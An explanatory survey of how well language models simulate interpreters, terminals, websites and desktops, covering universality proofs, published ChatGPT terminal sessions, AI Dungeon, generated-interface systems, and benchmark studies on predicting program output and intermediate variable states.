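A universal Turing machine can run any program, given enough time and tape. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, got a language model to simulate one. A model that always picks the most likely token and reads a limited amount of text is equivalent to a finite automaton, so Schuurmans gave Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, an external memory of named entries. The target was a very small universal machine with 15 states and two symbols. Each cycle had four steps:

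1. A short program fetched the prompt for the machine's current state and inserted the symbol at the current tape position.
2. The model worked out which of two actions applied.
3. It printed the symbol to write, the direction to move and the name of the next prompt.
4. Simple pattern matching stored these in memory.

Schuurmans kept the outside program simple so that the ability to run any program could not come from it alone. He then tested the model on all 29 cases that could arise, and it got every one right. Every longer run consists of these cases, so the model simulates the whole machine correctly. Other models failed. Schuurmans also could not get reliable results from "if, then, else" instructions, so he rewrote them all as "if, then".

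In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed the separate memory and stored the tape in the text itself. The model reads the two symbols at the front of a string and adds its output to the end. The reading window then moves forward by one symbol, so the string works like a queue. They translated the same universal machine into 2,027 rules, each giving the output for a particular pair of symbols. With all the rules in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro, another Google model, applied every one correctly.

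The paper concludes that the model needs no help beyond this form of decoding. That understates the help involved, because the output goes to the end of a string that may extend far beyond the window, rather than directly after the text the model has just read, as in ordinary decoding. Something outside the model has to store that string and move the window. The proof also needs the model to add two symbols at a time in 16 of the rules. Without these double additions, the string could never grow, and the system could only run programs that need no more space than their input takes up.

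The result also provides little information about language models in particular. The paper shows that a 4-gram model, which is a table giving the next symbol for each sequence of three, can simulate any Turing machine under the same decoding. A system can therefore be universal without containing any information about Linux or Python. It can also be extremely slow. With a string of 100 symbols, moving one cell to the left takes 200 steps and moving one cell to the right takes 980,400. A model that made one mistake every 100,000 steps would make about ten during a single move to the right.

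### An interpreter that must answer at once

Suppose a simulated Python interpreter receives a long program of swaps followed by `print(a)`. Real Python prints nothing during the swaps, so the next token has to be the answer. Printing every arrangement first would lose surface fidelity, but without doing so the model has to work out the result of all the swaps in a single step. If the conjecture is true, no transformer of fixed size can do this correctly for programs of every length, regardless of its training. Better instructions don't remove the limit because they don't change the number of layers.

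In reasoning mode, the model avoids this choice by writing its steps before the simulated output begins. Later experiments measure how much this helps. The model also avoids the choice when the program prints its variables after every swap, because the correct output then contains the steps.

None of these theorems predicts how often a model will make mistakes on a short program. The upper bounds apply to every transformer that meets their assumptions, including trained ones. The constructions only prove that suitable parameters exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that training might not find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) begins to address whether training can find them, with theory about learning to track state.

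Experiments suggest a gap between what models can represent and what they learn. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers trained to compose shuffles learned largely separate solutions for each list length, although one rule applied repeatedly would have worked for every length. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) finds a similar gap in multi-layer state-space models on tasks where the order of operations matters. A model that prints the wrong number after four swaps almost certainly has enough layers to track them, so the error must come from its training or its prompt.

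## Case reports of imagined computers, websites and game worlds

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anybody could type commands to a chat model, and many people published their sessions. Players of the text adventure AI Dungeon had been posting similar records since 2019. These transcripts come from uncontrolled tests, but they contain specific outputs that a reader can check.

### A Linux terminal inside ChatGPT

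Jonas Degrave, a researcher at DeepMind, published the best-known session in December 2022 on engraved.blog, under the title *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT*. A virtual machine is a computer that exists only in software, and a program normally carries out its instructions. Degrave, who credits the idea to Frederic Besse, told ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal and print only the terminal's output. He also told it that he would use curly brackets when he wanted to tell it something in plain English instead of entering a command.

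He first asked for the current directory, then looked around, created a file of jokes and displayed it. He then tried two short Python programs and a Docker container, which is a package of software with its own small filesystem. He checked for a graphics processor (GPU), tested the internet connection and looked up the latest version of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Finally, he requested ChatGPT's web address.

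| What Degrave asked for | Result | Kind of content |
|---|---|---|
| the current directory | the root directory | free |
| the files in the home directory | very few | free |
| the file of jokes | the jokes | free when first written, then recorded |
| a small Python calculation | the right answer | computable |
| the first ten prime numbers | the right list | computable |
| a greeting from a Docker container | the greeting | computable |
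| the machine's GPU | none | free |
| the latest PyTorch version | 1.12.1 | external |
| the page at ChatGPT's address | a language model named Assistant | external |

The last two count as external because Degrave compared them with the real internet. He sent the imagined Assistant a question about artificial intelligence and got a sensible reply. Then he sent it the terminal prompt, which started a second imagined computer inside the first.

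ChatGPT could have copied the returned jokes from earlier in the conversation, though Degrave took them as a sign that it understands that Linux machines keep state. He also suggested that ChatGPT had recognised itself at the chat address, but the words "openai" and "chat" in the address are enough to predict a chatbot made by OpenAI. The programmer Simon Willison (2022) described these replies as hallucinated responses from imagined versions of ChatGPT.

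### The prime numbers and the PyTorch version

The program for the primes took about 30 seconds on Degrave's own computer and about 10 seconds in ChatGPT. He remarked, probably as a joke, that the virtual machine was already faster than his laptop for some purposes. The program was deliberately inefficient. The version that survives in a later replay finds every prime below 59,049 by trial division, which takes well over 100 million divisions, and then discards all but the first ten.

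ChatGPT only had to write `[2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29]`, a familiar list. The time this took depended on the list's length and on how busy OpenAI's servers were. If Degrave had raised the limit from 59,049 to a billion, his laptop would have needed years, while ChatGPT could have printed the same ten numbers just as fast. Printing the sum of all the primes below 59,049 would have been a better test, because that number is much less likely to appear in training text.

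The PyTorch version, 1.12.1, is more puzzling because PyTorch's developers released it on 5 August 2022, almost a year after the stated end of ChatGPT's training data in September 2021. A real internet connection can't explain it, because a real request in December 2022 would have returned the latest version, 1.13.0.

The model may have extrapolated. PyTorch's version numbers rose steadily in its training text, the command was for the latest one, and 1.12.1 is a natural continuation. Alternatively, some of its training text may have been newer than OpenAI's stated date. Hackaday's *A VM in an AI* (2022) says the model was trained that summer but gives no source. OpenAI could also have introduced newer text while turning the base model into a chat model.

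A single output is compatible with either explanation, and regenerating the answer many times, as Shanahan and colleagues propose for false statements, might not decide between them. A spread of versions such as 1.10.2 and 1.11.0 would point to extrapolation, but a model that extrapolates could also give 1.12.1 every time. A better test would be to ask about things that can't be worked out by counting upwards, such as the bugs that 1.12.1 fixed or other events from the summer of 2022. Several correct answers would be strong evidence of newer training text.

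### Repeating the session

Tux Machines' *No Linux?* (2022) reported that Ars Technica tried the prompt on 5 December 2022 and found that it still worked. The documentation for LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, includes a fuller repeat called *ChatGPT Clone*. It sends Degrave's commands to another OpenAI model, with sampling set to always choose the most likely token.

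This imagined machine had a GPU. Its clock showed 15 May 2021, and it gave the latest PyTorch version as 1.8.1, which was correct for that date. The prompt didn't specify the hardware, so neither session was wrong about the GPU.

The replay also contains clear errors. Degrave's Docker command creates a script that should print "Hello from Docker", but in LangChain's copy the script lacks a closing quotation mark. The model printed the greeting the user evidently wanted, whereas a real shell would have stopped with a syntax error. When the simulated machine contacted the BBC's website three times, every reply took exactly 14.945 milliseconds, although real times vary a little. The second imagined computer gave its location as `/current/working/directory`, a placeholder from a manual.

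LangChain's program passed only the last two exchanges to the model, along with a general description of an AI assistant. By the fourth command, the instruction to act as a terminal was no longer in the input. Two exchanges that looked like a terminal session were enough for the model to keep printing terminal output, and to write the file of jokes when it received a request in curly brackets. Three commands later, the jokes had dropped out of the input too, so the model would have had to invent new ones to display the file.

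### A long session with its mistakes left in

One forum reader found Degrave's session so implausible that they suspected it came from a real Linux machine or that the results were heavily selected, and asked whether anyone could confirm it. Another user replied with a long transcript from 4 December. Some of its results are hard to explain by copying. For example, the user wrote a small C program that prints "ho ho", passed its source code through a command that changes every "h" to "g", then compiled and ran it. ChatGPT printed `go go`, a phrase that had not appeared before.

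The user later moved this program from one folder to another. ChatGPT printed nothing for the move, yet it gave an error when the user tried the old location and `go go` for the new one. So the model tracked at least one change that no output had shown. Between these successes it made many mistakes:

| Request | ChatGPT's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| run `yes` | an error message | the letter "y", repeated until someone stops it |
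| count the bytes in a file containing "hi there" | 10 | 9 |
| list the numbers from 7 to 22 that contain the digit 1 | 11, 17, 21 | 10 to 19, and 21 |
| run a loop that counts down from 6 to 3 and skips the second number | 5, 4, 3 | 6, 4, 3 |
| count the programs in the `/bin` folder | 179 | 56, according to the list ChatGPT had printed earlier |
| print a calendar for 1926 | March and August start a day late | March starts on a Monday, August on a Sunday |

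The command `yes` is an unusual case because a correct simulation of it would never finish. The other errors are ordinary failures of transition fidelity, and they all look like terminal output. In the calendar, for example, February ends on a Sunday and March begins on a Tuesday.

Errors also carry over into later outputs, because each output becomes part of the model's input. Near the start of the session, ChatGPT listed the wrong folder. It then followed that pattern and printed the same list for the next several commands, even when a command should have printed nothing. The user started getting better results after switching to the administrator account.

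Other people had mixed results with the imagined internet. One user got the basic commands to work but could not connect. That person's girlfriend succeeded after "looking up" a site's IP address and connecting to it directly. The model's internet access had not changed, but logs of someone troubleshooting a connection often end with a working one. Another user requested a BBC news feed and got one for December 2020, with plausible stories and links that did not work.

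A user who works with robots tried the standard tutorial for ROS, a set of programs for controlling them, and found the simulation as good as the real thing. When the user changed how often the program should send a message, the times in the log no longer matched the new rate. Tutorials usually show the default setting along with its output, so a model can do well on that case without being able to work out the output for other settings.

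Sometimes ChatGPT dropped the simulation. It gave one user a false cryptographic hash, and a minute later answered the same request by saying it was a text-based assistant and couldn't calculate hashes. Some users thought OpenAI was restricting the system while they were using it. Others found that regenerating the answer often brought the terminal back, which suggests that the behavior was partly random.

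### AI Dungeon

Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, released the first AI Dungeon in April 2019. It ran on a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2. The program printed a scene and offered numbered options that the model had generated, most of which made little sense. In December Walton moved to the largest version of GPT-2, trained it further on interactive stories and let players type anything. Within a week the game had 100,000 players.

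*2019: A.I. Dungeon*, a chapter in a history of text games, explains how the game differs from earlier text adventures. An ordinary text adventure records where each character is and what the player is carrying, and has rules for movement and combat. AI Dungeon had neither. Its model took in text and generated more, so if a player picked up a sword, the only record of it was the sentence that mentioned it.

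Walton's company later extended the input to the last eight exchanges between the player and the game. Anything older was lost unless the player had pinned it as a fact to be included every time. The company also trained a separate model to detect when the story implied that the player had completed a quest. This recovered a small part of the game's state from the text after it was written.

The game made the kinds of mistakes one would expect from such a design. Game Developer reported that it "occasionally loses track of situations over multiple turns". In the session that Futurism's *Get Ye Flask* describes, it named every character "Dan". Two researchers who tried to play as a unicorn found that the game kept treating them as human, even after they edited the story to correct it. Treating them as human contradicted the transcript, but reusing the name "Dan" broke no rule and may have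 been more a lack of variety than an error.

The game became more coherent when Walton's company added GPT-3 in 2020. Janelle Shane, an AI researcher who had played the December 2019 version, told Publishers Weekly (*AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons*, 2020) that the difference was striking. The company had also been feeding the model more text, so GPT-3 may not account for all of the improvement.

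### Software and pages generated on demand

Later systems put a language model inside a working computer program, so we have to ask which parts of the result the model invented and which a machine actually carried out.

One programmer built a filesystem for a real Linux computer and had GPT-4 models supply the contents of the files. When the user opens a file, Linux passes the request to an ordinary program, which sends the model a log of everything done so far and returns the model's answer as if it came from a disk. The user can ask for a script that doesn't exist, such as one named `generate_20_bytes_of_binary_data.py`. The model writes the script, and a real Python interpreter runs it to produce the output.

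The log records only the user's actions, so the model has to infer what the files now contain. In the programmer's example, the user writes `123` and a line break to a file, then writes `456` immediately after it. The model returns `123456` on a single line, though a real disk would have kept the line break. The programmer presents this as a success, which shows how easily such errors go unnoticed.

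WebSim, which appeared in 2024, does the same for websites. A user types any address, real or not, into a simulated browser, and a model writes the page. The guide *Prompt with URLs* notes that the model usually can't reach the real internet and instead predicts what a page at that address might contain. According to *Interactive WebSim*, WebSim produces working code in standard web languages. BGR's *Mind-blowing AI instantly makes artificial web pages from anything you type* (2024) reports that some of the menus worked.

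That code runs in the user's real browser. If the model writes a button that adds one to a counter, the browser does the adding, and the count stays correct even after a thousand clicks. The model can still write faulty code, but it no longer has to simulate each click.

An invented web page is harmless as long as the user knows it is invented. Willison asked ChatGPT to summarise articles at addresses it couldn't read. It made up stories that fit the words in each address and the style of the newspaper or satirical site named there. He called this an enormous usability flaw because people can easily convince themselves that ChatGPT has read the page.

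*Simulating a neural operating system with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* (Shin, Eslami and Sewak, June 2025) describes a Google prototype in which a model generates every screen of a computer desktop. Briefly's *From playwright to stage manager* complains that a folder closed and reopened five seconds later has lost some of its files and gained others. Google says the prototype keeps its state in a graph of screens held in memory. The graph prevents such changes only if the program shows the stored screen again, and the complaint suggests that the model generated a new one instead.

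Anthropic's "Imagine with Claude" was a similar desktop, open to some paying subscribers for five days in autumn 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* stated that no functionality was predetermined and no code prewritten. That was true of the applications, but they relied on ordinary software. Wintermeyer, in *AI desktop in Anthropic's browser*, found ready-made tools that let the model open windows and replace parts of the page. When he clicked on something, the model worked out how the application should respond and used the tools to show it.

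Wintermeyer found that files he created in a terminal also appeared in the file manager, although no disk stored them. For a database of lottery results, the model searched the real web instead of inventing the data. An analogue clock needed three corrections, and a session could hold only 100,000 tokens before he had to start again.

One of his failures occurred because the model couldn't see state that really existed, whereas ChatGPT's imagined terminal had no real state to consult. He asked the model to remove some yellow notes from the desktop. The notes were elements of a page in his browser, which the model couldn't see. Its displayed reasoning shows it guessing names that a programmer might have given to the notes. This worked once and sometimes failed when he repeated it.

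SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Claude gets interactive visuals to enhance learning* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Anthropic added interactive visuals to ordinary conversations with Claude and called them an expansion of Imagine. The visuals are temporary and may change or disappear as the conversation goes on. One example is a periodic table whose elements the user can click to learn more. Elements have real properties, unlike folders on an imaginary desktop, and a user who wants to learn chemistry will take the information as true.

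*Web World Models*, a paper from December 2025, describes a system in which ordinary code holds the rules of a game world and the model fills in descriptions, such as a planet's climate and dangers, in a fixed format. The world is too large to store, so the system generates each place when a player arrives. It uses hashing to make generation repeatable, so returning players should find the same planet.

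| System | What the model generates | What ordinary code does |
|---|---|---|
| Degrave's terminal | all of the output | passes the conversation to the model |
| AI Dungeon | the story | feeds back recent text and pinned facts |
| the GPT-4 filesystem | file contents and error codes | keeps the log and runs any scripts |
| WebSim | the code of each page | runs that code in the browser |
| Google's prototype | each screen | keeps a graph of screens |
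| Imagine with Claude | the applications and their responses | manages windows and searches the web |
| *Web World Models* | descriptions of places and things | applies the rules and keeps places the same |

Moving work from the model into ordinary code mostly removes the errors that a computer would not make. So when an imagined desktop behaves consistently, the program around the model may be partly responsible, and a fair test of the model has to separate the program's contribution from the model's.

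### What published sessions can establish

A transcript is good evidence that something is possible. The `go go` session, for example, shows that ChatGPT could follow a change to a program's source code at least once. The reports also cover a wide range of simulated systems. Besides Linux, people got ChatGPT to simulate an interpreter for an invented programming language and, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now pretending to be a Linux machine* describes, an old dial-up bulletin board with a chatter named Lisa. Single errors in the transcripts also suggest what to test.

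Case reports are poor evidence of error rates, because people choose what to publish. Suppose that a model got each command right half the time, that its errors were independent, and that 1,000 people each tried seven commands. About eight of them would see no mistakes ($1000 \times 0.5^7 \approx 7.8$). Those eight would have the most impressive sessions to share, and a reader who saw only those sessions would think the model was almost perfect.

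People also select outputs within a session. AI Dungeon let players undo, edit or regenerate any passage, and the researchers with the unicorn went back a few lines whenever their story turned into nonsense. LangChain's documentation combines more than one run, though it looks like a plain record. The first command prints `/home/user`, but the history passed to the model for the second command shows that output as `/`.

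The long transcript from 4 December avoids some of these problems, since its author left the mistakes in. Dividing the number of errors by the number of commands would still give a misleading error rate, because the user picked the commands out of curiosity and repeated some that had failed, and several wrong outputs were copies of earlier ones. To measure how often a model is right, researchers have to choose the commands before they see any output, run the same commands on a real machine and count every result.

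## Experiments on predicting what a program will print

Computer programs suit this kind of measurement because running them in a real interpreter gives the right answers. If a program uses no random numbers, clock or outside data, its source code and input completely determine its output. Everything it prints is then recorded or computable, in the terms used for the earlier terminal session. Researchers can test a model on thousands of such programs, make a program run longer by changing only its input, or stop it halfway and record its variables.

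The output of some programs depends on more than their source code. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict the terminal output of whole machine-learning experiments. That output also depends on the data, the installed software libraries and the time allowed, so the model needs information about those too. The experiments below mostly avoid this problem by using small, self-contained programs.

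### Short functions

In *Learning to Execute* (2014), Zaremba and Sutskever studied neural networks that interpret synthetic programs. In 2021, Nye and colleagues found that language models evaluate programs better when they write intermediate results on a "scratchpad", which is extra text before the answer. This result fits the later theorems on written steps.

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) was the standard test for several years. It has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input, and the model has to give the output. In a second task, the model gets the output and has to find an input that would produce it. Gu and colleagues had Code Llama 34B, a Meta model, write about 102,000 functions using common operations on strings, lists and dictionaries. They removed any that needed hard arithmetic or ran for more than two seconds, then picked 800 at random. They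 judged that a good programmer could solve each one in about a minute without taking notes.

GPT-4 gave the right output for 63% of the functions when it answered directly and for 81% when it wrote out its reasoning first. One function it got wrong reads the fourth number from the end of a list, then the third, the second and the last, adding each number to the end of the list as it reads it. For the list 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, the function adds 6, 3, 6, 6, because each addition changes which numbers are third from the end, second from the end and last. GPT-4 predicted that it would add 6, 1, 3, 1, the last four numbers of the original list. It evidently applied every step to the original list instead of the updated one.

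GPT-4 also failed on a function that removes any letters "a" from the end of a string, and then any letters "e". Given `xxxxaaee`, the function should return `xxxxaa`, because the string does not end in "a" when the first instruction runs. GPT-4 answered `xxxx`, as though the order of the two instructions did not matter. Yet when asked for an input that would produce `xxxxaa`, it correctly suggested `xxxxaae`.

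*CRUXEVAL-X* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) translated the test into other programming languages, for a total of 19. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, got around 70% right. Two small models trained only on Python correctly predicted 16% to 26% of the outputs in the other languages, compared with 25.6% in Python. The models had therefore learned some things about running code that were not specific to Python, although many of these languages look alike.

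These functions have since become too easy to separate the best models. In *Playing Psychic*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, got 94.1% right. They then chained functions so that the output of one became the input of the next. R1's accuracy fell to 79.1% with two functions and was 79.3% with three. If errors on each function were independent, accuracy would have been about 89% with two ($0.941^2$) and 83% with three ($0.941^3$).

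Chaining itself may therefore cause errors, or the functions that can be chained may be harder than average. A function in a chain can also simplify the problem, which makes the lack of a further drop less surprising. In an example from the paper, one function returns only the words "space" or "no", so the next function only has to process one short word.

### Training on records of real runs

Most source code doesn't show what each line does to the variables, so Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team trained a 32-billion-parameter model, Code World Model, on both code and the effects of each line. *CWM* (2025) explains how the team collected the training data.

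The team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables before each line. For example, a function might set `y = x + 1` and then return `y * 2`. If it is called with 3, the record first shows that `x` is 3 and the next line is `y = x + 1`, then that `y` is 4 and the next line is `return y * 2`, and finally that the returned value is 8. The model learned to predict these records, or traces, from the source code, which meant predicting both the state and the next action.

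The team also traced programming contest solutions and the tests of real software projects. The traces leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as changes to files, so they lack some of the information a terminal simulator would need. Some of that information came from 3 million recorded sessions in which AI agents edited files and typed commands on real machines.

The team trained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data to see what each kind contributed. It tested them on CRUXEval and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for a model to fix.

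| Added training data | CRUXEval outputs predicted | SWE-bench Verified problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| none | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| records of code changes on GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| the same, plus Python traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| the same, plus agent sessions | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Adding the traces raised the output-prediction score by 29.3 points but barely changed the bug-fixing score, which fell by 0.2 points, or about one problem in 500. The agent sessions raised the bug-fixing score by 3.7 points and the output-prediction score by 0.6. At least in models of this size, the two skills can improve separately. One likely reason is that an agent fixing a bug can run the code and read the real output, so it rarely has to predict it.

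A model's skill at programming is therefore weak evidence of how well it would simulate an interpreter, and vice versa. The gain of 29.3 points may overstate how much the traces would help with longer programs, because CRUXEval's short functions resemble those the team traced for training.

The team also compared different ways for the full-sized model to reach an answer on CRUXEval:

| How the model answers | Outputs predicted |
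|---|---|
| directly | 66.6% |
| after writing a full trace | 87.7% |
| after reasoning in ordinary language | 94.3% |

Writing a trace, a fixed record of every variable, took 497 tokens on average, while reasoning in ordinary language took 1,164. Traces had scored higher (87.3% against 83.3%) before the last stage of training, which rewarded the model for solving problems through reasoning. That stage raised the score for reasoning by 11 points and barely changed the score for traces. Ordinary language takes more tokens, but it lets a model check its work or skip repetitive parts.

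### Where a trained simulator still fails

*Debugging code world models* examines this model's remaining errors, which occur mostly in strings. On CRUXEval, strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the outputs the model got wrong. The model made no mistakes on 70 programs that nested five operations on other data, such as numbers or lists. With string operations, it got about 95% of single calls right but only 25% of programs that nested five. If the errors were independent, it would have got about 79% of the nested programs right ($0.953^5$).

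The paper attributes the weakness to the way the tokenizer divides text. The two characters `-.` form a single token when they stand alone, but in `a-.-.b` the tokenizer splits them up and merges them with their neighbours, so a model that looks for the token `-.` in that string won't find it. This could seriously handicap a simulated terminal, since almost everything in a terminal is a string, including file names and paths.

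Long runs fail for a different reason. The paper uses the shuffling problem with five variables, and the model writes down every arrangement as it goes. Its accuracy collapsed after 64 shuffles, mostly because it wrote a next line of code that was not in the program. When the researcher supplied the correct line each time, the model still tracked 90% of the runs correctly at 128 shuffles, or roughly one mistake in 1,200 updates if its errors were independent.

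In a simulated terminal, the user types the next command, so the model cannot lose its place in the same way. But the success with 128 shuffles depended on printing the whole state after every step, which terminals rarely do. Printing everything can also make a long loop produce so much text that the model reaches its token limit before the program ends.

*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) builds on the same training method. It trains models on records from a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its variables, and reports that they predict intermediate values accurately.

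### Longer runs and intermediate values

In October 2026, Chen, Bucur and colleagues published a more demanding test in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*. They collected 400 cases from 371 programs in Python and C++. Of the cases, 340 are problems from programming contests, 30 are textbook algorithms, and 30 are different inputs to one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks.

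Each case has a short input, a long input and four questions. Two questions ask for the final output, once for each input. The others use the long input and ask for the values of chosen variables, either partway through a loop or just after it ends. One of the contest programs has the following loop, which appears here in a more compact form with new variable names:

```
zeros, ones, total = 0, 0, 0
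for ch in S:
    if ch == '0':
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total += ones
print(total)
```

`S` is a string of zeros and ones. The program solves a puzzle about NAND, a logical operation that gives 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. It counts the stretches of the string that reduce to 1 when NAND combines their digits from left to right. Nobody needs to understand the puzzle to run the loop, though. For the short input, `00110`, it takes five steps:

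| Character read | `zeros` | `ones` | `total` |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The program prints 9. The long input is `01` repeated 501 times, which makes 1,002 characters, and the loop runs once for each. The four right answers are:

| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| final output for `00110` | 9 |
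| final output for the long input | 251502 |
| variables after 501 of the 1,002 characters | `total` is 63250, `ones` is 500 |
| variables after the whole loop | `total` is 251502, `ones` is 2 |

Chen and colleagues asked four models these questions, testing three of them with reasoning both on and off. The models could not run code, search or use other tools, and each had one attempt at each question. The researchers received all but 49 of the 11,200 planned answers. The table shows the percentage of received answers that were correct.

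| Model and reasoning setting | Short run, output | Long run, output | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 | 63.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
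| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 |

The version of DeepSeek V4 Pro tested is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol but scored lower. The study does not include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, so the strongest current models may be able to score higher than any model it tested.

Turning on reasoning mode made the largest difference, adding 49.6 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 55.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 33.1 for Qwen3.8-27B. The prompt asks for only the answer, in a fixed format, so a model with reasoning off has to start printing the result immediately. The comparison is not exact, because "off" for GPT-5.6 Sol means the lowest setting available, and the companies' "high" settings allow different amounts of computation. But these details are unlikely to explain such large gaps. These results favor leaving reasoning on when using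 a chat model as a Python interpreter.

Qwen3.8-27B with high reasoning was only 11 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on short runs, but 49 points behind on the variables inside the loop. Someone who tried only a few short programs with both models might think they were almost equally good interpreters.

The NetworkX cases were the hardest in the study. They use network simplex, which finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions about it, all about final outputs, and the other six settings answered none. One routine can't represent library code in general, but this is ordinary code from a widely used library, and a simulated Python interpreter could easily have to run it.

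### Why longer runs are harder

For the Python programs, Chen and colleagues could compare a model's answers on short and long inputs to the same source code. In 528 of the 2,397 pairs, the model was right only on the short input, and in 147 it was right only on the long one. Accuracy was therefore 15.9 percentage points lower on the long inputs (95% interval 12.1 to 20.1).

Nearly all of the clear evidence comes from the settings with high reasoning, where 339 answers went from right to wrong and only 26 from wrong to right. In the remaining settings, which had reasoning off, 189 answers went from right to wrong and 121 from wrong to right. A longer run there changed many answers but lowered the overall score only slightly, perhaps because many of the right answers were lucky guesses.

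Chen and colleagues warn that the longer inputs changed more than the length of the run. A longer input can also send the program down different branches, produce bigger numbers and need a longer answer. All of this happens in the NAND program. Its short input contains both repeated and alternating characters and gives a one-digit output, while its long input only alternates and gives a six-digit output. The questions about variables also differ because they use an altered program and ask for several values in a structured format. Chen and colleagues recommend that future studies test length more fairly by keeping the branches the same and repeating the work more times.

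They also looked for properties of a run that predict errors. One candidate was cumulative state load, which is the size of the program's data at each step, added up over all the steps:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |S_t|$$

Here $|S_t|$ is the size of the state at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. If models carry the state forward one step at a time, a higher load should give them more chances to make a mistake. In a first analysis, load was associated with errors in 14 of the 15 groups of Python results that allowed the comparison, which seemed to support this prediction. But the analysis mixed the four kinds of question and treated answers about the same program as independent.

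The association between load and error disappeared once Chen and colleagues adjusted for the question, the model, the number of steps and the largest size of the state. Doubling the load then multiplied the odds of an error by 0.86 (95% interval 0.73 to 1.01), which is no evidence that load adds to error. It isn't strong evidence against it either, because load and the number of steps are so closely correlated (0.93) that the analysis can hardly separate their effects.

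The number of steps was also a poor predictor of errors. Without load in the analysis, doubling the steps multiplied the odds of an error by 1.05, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.11. This analysis compares different programs on the same kind of question, so it need not contradict the paired results. A loop that repeats a simple pattern a thousand times may be easier to predict than twenty irregular steps. The number of branches in the source code did not reliably predict errors either.

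### Right answers that skip the steps

The long input to the NAND program can be solved without running the loop 1,002 times. After one copy of `01` the total is 2, after two copies it is 6, after three it is 12 and after four it is 20. The $k$-th copy adds $2k$, so after $n$ copies the total is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} 2k = n(n+1)$$

For 501 copies that gives 501 × 502 = 251,502. In the question about the middle of the loop, the program has read 501 characters, which make up 250 whole copies and one more `0`, so the total is 250 × 251 + 500 = 63,250.

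A model that prints 251502 may have written out every step, found the formula $n(n+1)$, or recognised the contest problem and solved it some other way. Chen and colleagues say that accuracy does not show which method a model used. The method is unimportant to someone who only wants this program's output, but it matters a lot if the program changes slightly or the input has no pattern. A random string of 1,002 zeros and ones would have no formula that simple, so a drop in accuracy on such strings would suggest that a model had relied on the pattern.

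Older models provide clear examples of skipping the simulation. In *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*, La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 to simulate eight sorting procedures. On some long lists, GPT-3.5 wrote much less text than on shorter ones and still gave the right answer. It had printed the numbers in order instead of continuing to simulate the procedure, which La Malfa and colleagues call a "lazy execution regime". With less common procedures, it wrote out what looked like an execution but got even short lists wrong.

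A model can predict the output of a sorting program without following its steps, because every correct procedure produces the same final list. The intermediate lists depend on the procedure. After one pass over 4, 2, 5, 1, 3, a bubble sort, which swaps neighbours that are out of order, has 2, 4, 1, 3, 5, while a selection sort, which swaps the smallest number into first place, has 1, 2, 5, 4, 3. Asking for the list after one pass would therefore reveal a model that sorts the numbers without following the program. Such shortcuts may partly explain the lower scores on variables in Chen and colleagues' study, although the different format of those questions could also explain some of the drop.

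Another test is to change a familiar program slightly. La Malfa and colleagues paired five well-known functions with variants of about the same length and difficulty, and removed the names that would identify them. One pair consisted of the Fibonacci sequence and the similar but less famous Padovan sequence. Another consisted of a function that tests whether a number is prime and one that tests whether the next number is prime. All three models did well on the famous versions and much worse on the variants, and instructions to simulate every step helped only a little. The models had probably learned what such code usually computes, and gave that answer even when the code computed something else.

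*CodeMind* (2024) describes a related case in which GPT-4 fixed a bug correctly despite being wrong about what the program would print. It had predicted the output without working through the program. The paper suggests that GPT-4 could tell from the function's name what the programmer wanted.

These results on shortcuts come from old models, and newer ones may do better on the same variants. Chen and colleagues' figures suggest that a current model may still guess or rely on recognition when it cannot reason first. With reasoning off, Qwen3.8-27B got 13.0% of the long runs and 12.2% of the short ones right, but none of the 800 questions about variables. If it had been carrying out the steps, it should have done better on the short runs and got at least some of the variables right.

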